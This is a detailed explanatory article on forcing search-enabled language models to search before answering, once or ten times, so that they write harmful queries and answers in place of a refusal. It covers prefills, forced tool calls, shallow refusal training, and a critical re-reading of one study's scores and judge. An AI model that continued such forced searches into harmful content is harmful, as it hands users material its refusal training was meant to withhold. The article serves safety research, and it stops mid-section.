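# Repeated search calls as a jailbreak of search-enabled language models

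## How search-enabled models work and where refusal can fail

A search-enabled model is a language model that can write a search query, read the results and continue its response. Most of these models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and they usually do if nobody interferes. But the refusal depends heavily on what the model writes first. When a user makes the response begin with a search, the model tends to write a query asking for the harmful thing itself. The results then become part of the response, and a model that would otherwise have refused may answer. Making the model search ten times before it answers can produce a series of harmful queries.

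The direct evidence on repeated search comes from one research group. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took models that refused well, made them search once or ten times in a row, and scored the queries and answers. Both treatments made the models markedly less safe, and searching before the refusal reduced safety much more than searching after it.

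### The search loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The model has no connection to a search engine of its own. A program running around it supplies one. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe the version of this loop that the main study follows:

1. The model reasons in writing about what it knows and what it still needs.
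2. If it needs something, it writes a query between two markers, one that opens a search and one that closes it.
3. The program detects the closing marker, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the response between another pair of markers.
4. The model continues from there, with the results now part of the text it is continuing. It can reason again and search again.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer between answer markers, or when it has used up a fixed number of actions.

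A search call is one query and the results it returns. Yang and colleagues give a harmless example with two search calls. The question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. The model notes that it has to find the country first. Its first query is about the politician and his party, and the results point to the Labor Party in Mexico. Its second query is about who won Mexico's 2018 presidential election, and it uses the results to answer that Andrés Manuel López Obrador won. Multi-step search is useful because later queries can use what earlier ones found, but this also lets a harmful search grow more specific as it goes.

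In the search loop, the model writes the reasoning and the queries, and the program inserts the search results into the same response. In Jin and colleagues' loop, the program also adds a first-person sentence whenever the model produces neither a query nor an answer, stating that the last action was wrong and needs a rethink. The model continues from all of this text as it would from its own.

Commercial systems work the same way. In OpenAI's guide to function calling, a developer's application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, the application runs it and sends back the output, and the model then either answers or makes more calls. The model normally chooses whether to search. Reasoning models can also refine their searches as they read, according to OpenAI's web search guide.

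### Training to refuse and training to search

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, gives it no particular habit of refusing requests. The model learns to refuse during instruction tuning, when developers train it first on good example responses written by people and then on judgments about which of several responses is better. The resulting instruction-tuned model follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. A jailbreak is any technique that gets such a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

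Yang and colleagues borrow a distinction between two kinds of jailbreak from Wei and others. The first kind sets two things the model learned against each other, such as following instructions and refusing. The second puts the request into a form that safety training never covered, such as a cipher. Yang and colleagues place forced search in the first kind, because instruction tuning taught the model to refuse and later training taught it to search.

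That later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and an algorithm makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. Jin and colleagues train the model to answer factual questions using the search loop, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The algorithm also leaves the retrieved text out of its calculations, so the model learns to write queries and use results but not to reproduce web pages. One 7-billion-parameter model did 41% better on question answering with this training than with various methods that retrieve text without it.

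Yang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly kept refusing harmful requests after being trained to search, even though the training questions contained no harmful requests to refuse. The search-trained models still opened almost every response to a harmful request with an explicit refusal, much as the instruction-tuned models had before. The weakness appears only when something else replaces that opening refusal.

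### Why so much depends on the first words

Chat models usually refuse in the first few words of a response, using much the same phrases each time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model of similar size began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

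They then tested the base versions of these models, which had no safety training. With no prefilled text, the Llama base model had a harmful rate (the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe) of 68.6%. When they began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining is enough to explain this, because in ordinary writing a passage that begins by declining to help seldom goes on to help.

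So there is a shortcut available to refusal training. It can make a few opening words very likely and leave the rest of the model's behavior roughly as it was. To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues went through harmful answers one token at a time. At each position *k* they compared the tuned and the base model's predictions for the next token, given the request *x* and the part of the harmful answer before that position:

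$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. It was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, which means the tuned model's predictions were much closer to the base model's once the answer was under way.

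Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how the model is trained. People who write example responses do not write ones that start by helping with a crime and then stop and refuse. Training on the model's own responses does not fill this gap either, because once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model almost never starts by helping, and so training almost never penalizes how it continues from there.

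A prefill exploits this by placing text at the start of the model's response, which the model then has to continue. Unlike an instruction, which the model can refuse, the prefill takes up the space where a refusal would have begun. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Unlike those prefills, which already contained harmful text, a prefill that opens a search call contains no harmful text and does not express agreement. The model still has to write a query, and because it has only the user's request to work from, the obvious query is the request itself. Yang and colleagues report that the model almost always writes a request-mirroring query, which repeats the harmful request nearly word for word.

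The Llama-2 and Gemma results are from 2024. Later work suggests that shallow refusal results from particular training methods, and that a model can internally represent content as harmful and still not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful responses. Signs that the content was harmful grew clearer as the response went on, but they were strong only when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the model's turn, and were much fainter at the response's own tokens.

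*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppresses unsafe text well past the opening of a response. Between the 20th and the 100th token, its measure of that suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models, and the models resisted prefills better. But search queries differ from unsafe answers, so this resistance may not carry over to them.

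### How someone can cause a search

The simplest way to make a model search before answering is to tell it to, which any user can do. In ChatGPT, a user can also pick the search tool from a menu, and OpenAI offers web search even to people who have not signed in. But the model can still refuse first or ignore the instruction. In the main study, the smaller of the two models (Llama-3.2-3B) failed to begin with a search in 52.2% of cases when it had a local document collection to search, and in 68.6% when it had the web. Instructed repeated search, in which the attacker asks in words for ten searches, has the same drawback for the attacker.

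A prefill is more reliable. In a forced first search, the attacker starts the model's response with either the marker that opens a search call or a short sentence announcing a search, and the model writes the query. For forced repeated search, Yang and colleagues inserted the same text again after each set of results, with no reasoning between searches. After ten searches, all with queries the model wrote, they inserted the marker that opens the final answer.

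Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware from downloaded weights can write the start of its response, called a prefill, because they control every token. On a hosted service, this depends on the provider, and some block it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that a prefill now returns an error on those models. Yang and colleagues describe their attacks as reproducible by everyday users, which is true for people who run open models but overstated for people who use a chat website. The researchers put even their instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer sets before a conversation begins. Website visitors usually cannot edit the system prompt or the start of the response. They can put the instruction in their own message, but that is a somewhat different test.

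Developers who build on a hosted model may also be able to require a tool call instead of letting the model decide, which is the default. OpenAI lets a developer require at least one call or name the function the model must use. Such a setting can work by prefilling the response. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's interface does this when a developer forces a tool, so the model writes no text before the call, even if the developer asks for some. The model also skips the private reasoning that would otherwise come first. Anthropic built the feature for ordinary software, and its newest models do not support it, but where it works, it removes the same opening text in which the model could have refused.

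*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024) uses harmless examples to show the difference between letting a model choose whether to call a tool and forcing it to call one. When a Claude model could choose, it answered a question about the color of the sky from memory and called a web search to find the latest winner of the Miami Grand Prix. When it was forced to use a tool that records a message's sentiment, it called that tool even when the message asked for a sum.

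The developer chooses this setting, and the person using the finished application cannot change it. Some products are designed to search first. For example, a search model that OpenAI keeps available for older integrations always retrieves information from the web before it responds. Such a service may still check the request before it searches, so the order alone does not make it unsafe.

### The user as the adversary

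Forced-search jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection, another well-known security problem that search creates. In prompt injection, the adversary hides instructions in a web page, and an innocent user's model retrieves the page and follows them. In a forced-search jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and the pages can be ordinary. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between searching the live web and searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A defense that looks for planted instructions in web pages would not detect this attack.

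Suppose a user asks for instructions for a crime that has three stages. The two columns below follow the pattern of an illustration in the main study but omit its content.

| | Model left alone | Forced repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A refusal, with a reason | A search marker that the user supplied |
| First query | The legal consequences of the crime | The request, nearly word for word |
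| Later queries | None needed | One query for each stage of the crime |
| Answer | Safe information about the law | Details of each stage |

The left-hand column shows a safe diversion. Qwen-2.5-7B, the larger of the two models, often responded this way. The behavior seems to come from instruction tuning, since the version without search training also tended to refuse and then offer something harmless. Llama-3.2-3B usually refused and stopped there, without searching. Some queries that followed a refusal were still harmful, but a refusal that included some explanation gave the model a safer subject to search for.

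In the right-hand column, the model never gets that subject. Its first query passes the harmful request to the search engine, and the results can supply terms for the next queries, just as the first search in the election example supplied the name of the country. In the study's illustration, a single forced search led to a partial answer that ended in a refusal, while repeated searches led to a detailed answer. The narrower queries may also look more innocent than the request they serve, since a student or journalist might well ask about one stage of a crime.

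## How the main experiment was set up and how to read its scores

Yang, Padarha, Lee and Mahdi published their study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026 with a fifth author, Ball. In the revision, they added larger models and more requests, and changed how they calculate percentages. Readers may therefore see the largest fall in refusal given as 60%, 41% or 33%. The 60% and 33% figures are for ten forced searches, and the 41% figure is for one. The 33% figure is also calculated differently from the other two.

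### Models, search engines and attacks

The first version used two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 7 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers trained an instruction-tuned version and a base version of each to search. After this training, they attacked the two instruction-tuned models and treated the scores of the two base models as the lower bound of safety.

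The revision adds Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters and a second training algorithm. The group trained one model for each of the 16 combinations of four sizes, two algorithms and two kinds of search. Training with a different random seed can produce a somewhat different model, so a single run leaves some doubt about any one number. The group responds that the results agree across all 16 combinations. This agreement is good support for the general pattern, but it helps less with forced repeated search, where the detailed scores still come from the two original models.

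One of the two search engines searched a fixed copy of English Wikipedia from 2018, which the researchers cut into about 21 million passages of roughly 100 words. A program picked the ten passages closest in meaning to the query, another model reordered them, and the top three went into the response. The other search engine was Google, and its top three results were used too. Wikipedia has few working instructions for crimes, so when a model that searches only Wikipedia writes a detailed harmful answer, some of the detail probably comes from the model's pretraining.

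The researchers tried two instructions and three prefills to force the first search. Two of the prefills lead straight into a search, and the third puts a refusal before it. The repeated-search versions use the same wording. Two other prefills, which only open with agreement, serve as a comparison. The headline percentages come from the variant of each attack with the lowest combined scores for refusal and answer safety, so they describe the most successful wording the researchers tried, not a typical one.

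The models also never made close to ten searches in a row during training, where the settings allowed at most two searches per question with the first algorithm and four with the second. The revision calls the prefilled version a "diagnostic upper bound" because prefilling controls so much of the response.

### Which requests the repeated-search results rest on

The harmful requests come from four public benchmarks used to test refusal: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench. Each request is a one-sentence question or command on a subject such as financial crime, fake news or abuse. The study therefore does not cover requests spread over several messages or hidden inside a longer task.

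The first version used a random sample of 299 requests. The revision reports 1,170, but its repeated-search table has the same values as the first version's. For example, with local search and no attack, answer safety is 89.5 for Qwen and 96.2 for Llama in both versions. The revision also gives Qwen a score of 50.9 after ten searches, the same score that produces the first version's headline figure of 82.5%. Averages over nearly four times as many requests would almost never match to the decimal. The repeated-search results therefore rest on the original 299 requests, not 1,170.

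There is also some doubt about the larger number, 1,170. It is the sum of 299 and 871, and 871 is the size of a pool of harmful instructions that the revision mentions when describing its human raters. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of refusal in different languages, uses a public collection built from three of the same four benchmarks, with 260 harmful requests for training, 39 for validation and 572 for testing. The first two groups add up to 299, and all three add up to 871. If Yang and colleagues used the same split, the 299 requests are already among the 871, and a total of 1,170 counts them twice. The matching numbers are the only evidence for this, and Yang and colleagues do not describe their sample that way.

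For the large effects, 299 requests are enough. Scores between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 50, so if the requests are a fair sample, the standard error of their average is at most

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{299}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}.$$

A fall of 29 points is much too big to be due to chance in which requests the researchers sampled, but a difference of three or four points between two wordings of an attack could easily be. The researchers also had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so the same request always gets the same response. This makes the scores exact for these requests, but another sample would give a somewhat different average, so the revision goes too far in concluding that the scores are exact readings of each model.

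### Three scores from one judge

A language model graded all the responses and queries. It gave each one a whole number from 1 to 5, following written descriptions of each grade, and the researchers then stretched the grades to run from 0 to 100. Higher is always safer. The descriptions amount to the following:

| Grade | Rescaled | Refusal score | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
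| 5 | 100 | Refuses and gives no information | Nothing harmful | Query would not find help with causing harm |
| 4 | 75 | Mostly refuses, may touch on the topic | Very minor problems | Query would find very little |
| 3 | 50 | Gives some information but hesitates | Some harmful content | Query might find some |
| 2 | 25 | Gives most of it, with a short warning | A lot of harmful content | Query would find a lot |
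| 1 | 0 | Answers in full without a warning | Extreme or dangerous content | Query would find what is needed to cause harm |

The search safety score applies to each query separately. The refusal and answer safety scores apply to the whole response except the retrieved results, so they cover the model's reasoning and queries as well as its final answer. A response with several harmful queries and a harmless final answer can therefore lose points for answer safety. Because the three scores overlap, a fall in all three is weaker confirmation than three separate measurements would be.

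The grades also measure how harmful a text looks, not whether its instructions are correct or would work. A confident but useless answer can therefore score as badly as a dangerous one.

### How far the judge agrees with people

The judge is the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, an open model built to grade other models' output. *Prometheus 2* (2024) reports correlations above 0.5 between the judge's scores and those of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and human raters. On one benchmark, a larger version of the judge had a correlation of 0.555 with human raters, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4. That is moderate agreement, and the benchmarks were not about search queries.

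Yang and colleagues' comparison of the judge with human graders is more relevant. In the first version, one person graded 50 responses and the 88 queries in them. The rank correlation between that person's grades and the judge's was 0.88 for refusal, 0.82 for answer safety and 0.86 for search safety. The revision describes 100 responses and two raters, and again reports correlations of at least 0.82. The judge came within one grade of the human raters at least 82% of the time, though one grade is 25 points after rescaling.

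A rank correlation measures whether two raters put the responses in the same order, so it would be 1 even if the judge scored every response exactly one grade too high. The people did consistently give lower scores than the judge, and the researchers found two causes. The judge was too generous when a response presented harmful material in a neutral tone, even if the material plainly helped with the request. Also, when a search found nothing useful and the model wrote a more refined query, the judge often treated this as reluctance and raised the refusal score, although the model was trying harder to comply.

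Because the judge was lenient, the attacked models were probably less safe than their scores indicate. The effect on comparisons is harder to predict. The judge makes errors when a model comments on poor search results and tries again, which the model can do after one forced search but not during ten. The judge may therefore overrate the model's safety more after one search than after ten, which would exaggerate the difference in refusal between them. The human grades cannot be used to check this, because in both versions they cover only Qwen after one forced search.

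The same mistake may help explain why the lower bound is not near zero. The search-trained base models that set it routinely wrote harmful queries and answers, yet their refusal scores were between 31.0 and 42.8.

### One result, three percentages

With web search, the search-trained Qwen model has a refusal score of 91.1 when nobody interferes and 62.1 after ten forced searches. The search-trained base model scores 42.8. The fall is 29 points, and there are two ways to turn it into a percentage:

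$$\frac{91.1-62.1}{91.1}=32\% \qquad\qquad \frac{91.1-62.1}{91.1-42.8}=60\%$$

The left-hand calculation gives the share of its starting score that the model lost. The right-hand calculation gives that loss as a share of the gap between the starting score and the score of the search-trained base model, so 100% would mean the attacked model had become as unsafe as a model with no refusal training. The first version uses the right-hand calculation for its headline figures.

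The same arithmetic applies to Qwen's other scores, here with local search:

| | No attack | Attacked | Base model | Points lost | Share of starting score | Share of distance to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety, ten searches | 89.5 | 50.9 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 43% | 82.5% |
| Search safety, one search | 72.3 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 49.6 | 69% | 80.5% |

Measuring the distance to the base model is a reasonable way to see how much of the benefit of instruction tuning is left, but the result then also depends on the base model, which nobody attacked. With local search, the instruction-tuned and base models differ in search safety by 61.6 points for Qwen and 36.5 for Llama. The same 20-point fall would therefore count as 32% for Qwen and 55% for Llama.

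In its text on repeated search, the revision reports maximum falls of 33.3% for refusal, 43.2% for answer safety and 62.0% for search safety, all as shares of the starting score. The 43.2% matches, to within rounding, Qwen's fall from 89.5 to 50.9, which the first version reported as 82.5%. The percentage is lower in the revision because the calculation changed, not because the attack became weaker.

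The group did not make the change everywhere. On the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, the abstract of the revised paper, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, still gives reductions of up to 41.2% in refusal, 66.6% in answer safety and 82.4% in query safety. Those are the first version's figures for one forced search, measured against the base model. On that scale, ten searches reduce refusal more than one does, by 60.0% rather than 41.2%. Comparing the abstract's 41.2% with the revision's 33.3% for ten searches would wrongly suggest the opposite.

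The first version's abstract also mixes results from the two attacks. The 60.0% drop in refusal and the 82.5% drop in answer safety come from the attack with ten searches, while the 82.4% drop in search safety comes from the attack with one. Each figure is the largest drop across the models and search engines, so no single experiment produced all three.

Both abstracts misleadingly describe the first of these figures as a fall in "refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses, but the study measured an average grade. An average of 62.1 could mean that the model refused 62.1% of requests outright and fully answered the rest, or that it never refused outright and its responses were split about evenly between grades 3 and 4. Even if every response had been either a complete refusal or a complete answer, the refusal rate would have fallen from 91.1% to 62.1%, a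 drop of about a third, not 60%. On the original grading scale, the average fell from about 4.6 to about 3.5, or from near-complete refusal to between a strong and a partial refusal.

### Why safer queries can come with a worse answer

Search safety is an average over all the queries, and it can rise when the model adds harmless queries to harmful ones. Suppose a model makes one search, and the query gets the lowest score. Its search safety is 0. Now suppose it makes ten searches, of which the first three score 0 and the other seven score 100:

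$$\frac{3\times 0+7\times 100}{10}=70$$

The average has gone up by 70 points, but the model has made three harmful searches where it made one before. The results of all three are still in the response when the model writes its answer, despite the seven harmless searches. Llama behaved somewhat like this. Its queries became safer after the first three to five of the ten searches, but its answers were less safe than after a single search. A count of harmful queries per request would have shown the increase that the average does not show.

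The average also leaves out requests for which the model did not search, which matters most for Llama. When it was not forced to search, Llama wrote only 23 queries with local search and 21 with web search across the 299 requests. The judge rated 12 queries in each group as very harmful or worse, and the search safety scores were 41.3 and 37.5. These scores look poor even though Llama almost never searched, and with so few queries, the standard error could be as high as 10 points.

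When the researchers forced a search, every request produced at least one query, and Llama's search safety with local search fell from 41.3 to 12.6. The first score covers only the few requests for which Llama chose to search, while the second covers all 299. If a request with no search counted as fully safe, and each of the 23 queries made without an attack came from a different request, Llama's score without an attack would be about 95. By that measure, forcing a search reduced Llama's safety far more than the published scores suggest.

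## One forced search compared with ten

In the two smaller models, forcing a single search causes most of the decline in query safety and, on average, about two-thirds of the decline in refusal and answer safety. Forcing nine more searches makes the answers considerably less safe and usually weakens refusal further. The extra searches themselves may not be the reason, because the ten-search attack also stops the model from reasoning between searches and makes it answer at the end.

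### Results with the same wording

Two of Yang and colleagues' prefills lead straight into a search: the bare search marker (the marker prefill) and the short announcement (the sentence prefill). To isolate the effect of more searches, it is best to compare one search with ten using the same prefill. With the marker prefill and local search, the scores were:

| | No intervention | One forced search | Ten forced searches |
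|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal score | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 7B, answer safety | 89.5 | 73.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 7B, search safety | 72.3 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3B, refusal score | 97.1 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3B, answer safety | 96.2 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3B, search safety | 41.3 | 12.6 | 34.8 |

The nine extra searches lowered Qwen's refusal about as much as the first one did (15.0 points after 15.8) and lowered its answer safety more (22.2 points after 16.4). Llama's refusal fell by 23.1 points at the first search and by only 5.2 more over the other nine. Its answer safety fell by 23.0 points and then by another 14.2.

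Search safety fell steeply with one search, then partly recovered with ten, rising 5.4 points for Qwen and 22.2 for Llama. Because this score averages over queries, the recovery does not mean that ten searches are safer than one.

The other combinations of model, search engine and prefill follow the same pattern. Each cell below gives the score after one forced search and then after ten.

| | Refusal score | Answer safety | Search safety |
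|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, local search, sentence prefill | 71.8 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 52.7 | 22.7 → 33.2 |
| Qwen, web search, marker prefill | 78.1 → 62.1 | 74.8 → 55.2 | 28.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen, web search, sentence prefill | 71.2 → 70.4 | 62.1 → 51.7 | 21.5 → 34.1 |
| Llama, local search, sentence prefill | 79.3 → 76.5 | 70.9 → 64.5 | 13.5 → 39.5 |
| Llama, web search, marker prefill | 75.5 → 65.2 | 75.0 → 56.9 | 11.4 → 35.0 |
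| Llama, web search, sentence prefill | 80.9 → 71.8 | 68.6 → 63.5 | 14.3 → 23.8 |

Eight pairs of results compare one search with ten, including the two marker-prefill comparisons with local search. In all eight, refusal and answer safety were lower with ten searches than with one, and search safety was higher. On average, the first search lowered refusal by 18.5 points and answer safety by 22.8, and the other nine together lowered them by another 8.5 and 13.6.

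The eight pairs share two models and 299 requests, so they are not eight separate confirmations. Two of the drops in refusal, of 0.8 and 2.8 points, are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence on answer safety is stronger, with drops of more than 10 points in six of the eight pairs.

The extra searches did more harm with the marker prefill than with the sentence prefill. This is partly because the sentence prefill had already damaged the answers more with a single search, for both models and both search engines.

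### Why the study reports a smaller difference

Yang and colleagues say in their text that ten searches reduced Qwen's answer safety from 65.4 to 50.9, a fall of 14.5 points, compared with 22.2 in the first table. They compare the most effective prefill for one search with the most effective prefill for ten. For Qwen, the 65.4 comes from the sentence prefill and the 50.9 from the marker prefill. For Llama, both numbers come from the marker prefill, so the published fall from 73.2 to 59.0 is already a matched comparison.

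The smaller figure for Qwen fairly estimates how much an attacker who can choose any wording gains by forcing ten searches instead of one. The larger figure better measures the effect of the extra searches, because the wording stays the same.

The revision also makes a mistake about queries. It attributes the largest drops on all three measures to the ten forced searches, including a 62.0% drop in search safety. But with ten forced searches, search safety fell by at most 54.1%, from 72.3 to 33.2. The 62.0% figure matches a different attack, in which the researchers asked Qwen to search ten times but didn't force it to, and its search safety fell to 27.5. A single forced search lowered it further, to 22.7.

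### Larger models

Yang and colleagues also tested two larger Qwen models with web search, using the second training algorithm:

| | No intervention | One forced search | Ten forced searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, refusal score | 94.5 | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 14B, answer safety | 92.5 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen 14B, search safety | 22.8 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 32B, refusal score | 96.0 | 80.8 | 72.6 |
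| Qwen 32B, answer safety | 97.8 | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 32B, search safety | 51.0 | 31.5 | 23.0 |

Ten searches again did more harm than one. The 14B model lost 31.0 points of refusal in total, about as much as the 7B model did with web search and the marker prefill (29.0). The 32B model lost 23.4 points and stayed safer than the 14B model on every measure, which suggests size helps somewhat. But each result comes from a single training run, and the 7B model's scores come from the other training algorithm, so the three models differ in more than size. The 32B model still lost 28.8 points of answer safety, and more than half of that loss came from the nine extra searches.

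With ten searches, search safety fell by another 1.0 point in the 14B model and 8.5 points in the 32B model. The recovery in the smaller 7B and 3B models is therefore not a general effect of searching more.

The 14B model's search safety was only 22.8 even without an attack, although it refused well. As with Llama, that average may come from only a few searches, and the revision does not report how many.

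### How the queries change over ten searches

When the researchers force ten searches, the model writes ten queries for every request, so they can follow the same requests from the first query to the tenth. After one forced search, the model can stop or continue, so later queries come only from the requests where it searched again.

Qwen often kept searching after the forced search. The 100 responses that human raters graded in the revision, all produced with one forced search and the marker prefill, contained 176 queries. Only 76 of these queries were not forced, so at least 24 responses must have stopped after the forced search. The responses averaged fewer than two queries each, so the cascade of further harmful searches that a single trigger sets off, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, was usually short. For Qwen, the comparison is therefore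 between about two searches and ten.

Qwen's queries stayed harmful through all ten forced searches. At every position, they were less safe than those of the instruction-tuned model without search training. The score also changed little, from 29.4 after one forced search to an average of 34.8 over ten, with local search and the marker prefill.

The queries changed in how specific they were. In Yang and colleagues' example, the first query repeats a request for help with a crime. Later queries name particular methods, except for one that returns to the broad request, and the last asks for the steps of a single method. The answer then describes that method in four steps. After just one forced search on the same request, Qwen did some of this narrowing by itself. It wrote that the results did not fully answer the request, then searched in more and more detail for a method they mentioned.

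Llama's queries became safer after the first three to five searches, even though the model could not reason between searches. In the study's example, the first three queries are harmful, the later ones are about prevention and protection, and the final answer is a refusal.

The average scores suggest that this drift was usually less complete. Suppose Llama's first four queries were as harmful as its queries after one forced search, which scored 12.6 with local search. To bring the average over ten queries up to 34.8, the other six would need an average of

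$$\frac{10\times 34.8-4\times 12.6}{6}\approx 50.$$

A score of 50 is the middle of the scale. If the early phase lasted three queries, the rest would average about 44, and if it lasted five, about 57. So the later queries were safer than the early ones, but many were probably not harmless. With web search and the sentence prefill, the recovery was much smaller, from 14.3 to 23.8.

Safer queries also do not guarantee a safe answer. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that search agents can split a harmful request into queries that are each harmless, then combine the results into a harmful answer. The study did not force repeated searches, but its finding shows that any score that judges queries one at a time can miss this harm.

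Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama's early harmful searches were enough to produce harmful answers. The fall in answer safety from 73.2 to 59.0 is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the judge scores the queries along with the final answer. A refusal after three harmful queries could score lower than an equally safe refusal after one.

### Asking for ten searches

In instructed repeated search, the models were told to search exactly ten times but mostly made far fewer searches. Qwen made 2.1 extra searches on average and Llama made 0.52. Llama typically wrote a single query.

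Instructing the models to search ten times gave scores close to those for an instruction to search once. Across the two models, two search engines and two wordings, the refusal score changed by between −1.1 and +3.3 points. Answer safety fell in five of the eight comparisons and rose in three. The two largest changes were both for Qwen, a fall of 8.2 points with one wording and a rise of 6.6 with the other, so there is no consistent effect.

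An instruction to search once could reduce Qwen's safety as much as a prefill. With local search, the more effective of the two instructions reduced Qwen's refusal score to 71.5 and its answer safety to 64.9, slightly below the results for either prefill. Llama was less affected, scoring 79.2 and 80.6, probably because it often did not search when told to. A prefill therefore mainly helps an attacker force many searches, or force a search on a model that does not follow the instruction.

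Newer models might more faithfully follow an instruction to search ten times. *DeepStress* (2026) counted various agents' searches while reducing the quality of the retrieved documents. Most of the specialized open-weight models searched only a few times. Agents based on GPT models searched about as little at low reasoning effort, but far more at high effort, and generally more still when the documents were poor.

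Qwen and Llama may therefore have failed to search ten times because of how models of their kind are trained, not because of a general limit. But a model that searches many times is dangerous only if it also accepts harmful requests, and *DeepStress* examined how agents handle bad documents, not whether they refuse such requests.

### Searching after a refusal, and agreeing without searching

This table compares the marker prefill with the one that puts a refusal before the search and with the two that only express agreement, one of a single word and one slightly longer. All the scores are for local search:

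| Prefill | Qwen refusal | Qwen answers | Qwen queries | Llama refusal | Llama answers | Llama queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| One-word agreement | 85.1 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 25.5 |
| Longer agreement | 79.9 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 73.1 | 25.2 |
| Search marker | 76.7 | 73.1 | 29.4 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 12.6 |
| Refusal, then one search | 92.5 | 70.9 | 46.0 | 93.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
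| Refusal and search, ten times | 93.5 | 66.7 | 42.9 | 96.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 |

When a refusal came before the search, the refusal score barely changed, but the answers became much less safe. The refusal scores were high partly because the researchers inserted the refusal themselves and the judge graded the response with it included. The model still wrote harmful queries right after the refusal and used what it found. A refusal of a few words evidently did not redirect the search as Qwen's own longer refusals often did.

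Repeating the refusal before each of ten searches made the answers worse than one refusal and one search did, but only by 4.2 points for Qwen and 8.0 for Llama. With web search, the answers were worse by 11.8 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama. Llama also switched to harmless queries sooner, and in the study's example only its first query was harmful.

The agreement prefills help show which part of the damage comes from searching. Yang and colleagues conclude that search prefills are more effective than agreement. This is clearly true for queries, since Qwen's search safety was at least 60 after agreement but less than 30 after a forced search. For answers, it depends on the wording of the prefill. The longer agreement and the search marker gave answer safety scores within two points of each other for both models and both search engines. Only the sentence prefill did clearly more damage than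 agreement, by 2.2 to 12.4 points.

So after a single forced search, much of the harm to answers may come from replacing the opening refusal, and the search itself may add little. One disadvantage of agreement for the attacker is that the model can still refuse afterwards, and Qwen sometimes agreed and then declined in the same sentence. After a search marker, the model naturally writes a query next, so it has searched before it can refuse.

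Ten forced searches lowered answer safety well below any score that agreement produced. For Qwen with local search, answer safety was 50.9 with the marker prefill, compared with 71.3 for the longer agreement. However, the marker was inserted at ten points in the response and the agreement at only one. Yang and colleagues did not test inserting agreement repeatedly.

### Whether repetition itself does the harm

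Yang and colleagues found that the ten-search attack as a whole is more harmful than one forced search. They did not force two, three or five searches, so there is no evidence that each search makes the model a little less safe. The extra damage could have been complete by the third search or could have appeared only near the tenth. The attack also differs from one forced search in several ways besides the number of queries.

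The loss of reasoning is probably the most important of these differences. After one forced search, the model can comment on the results, identify the request as harmful and refuse. During ten forced searches, the researchers insert the next search as soon as the results arrive, so the model can write an objection only in the queries. The response then has less room for hesitation or warnings, which could reduce the refusal score even if the model is no more willing to help.

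The researchers also insert the marker for a final answer after the tenth search, whereas after one forced search they leave the timing of the answer to the model. The marker signals that an answer comes next, though the model can still refuse, as Llama did in the study's example. Yang and colleagues did not report a test of one search followed by the same marker, which would show how much the marker matters.

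Ten searches also make the response much longer. With local search, they add about 3,000 words of results, far more than in the model's training. Added length can weaken refusal even when the added text is harmless.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* with 50 clearly harmful requests. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of other text before each request and measured how often the model complied. Some of this text was harmful questions and answers, as in earlier attacks of this kind. Some was harmless questions and answers, one example repeated many times, ordinary prose or meaningless filler.

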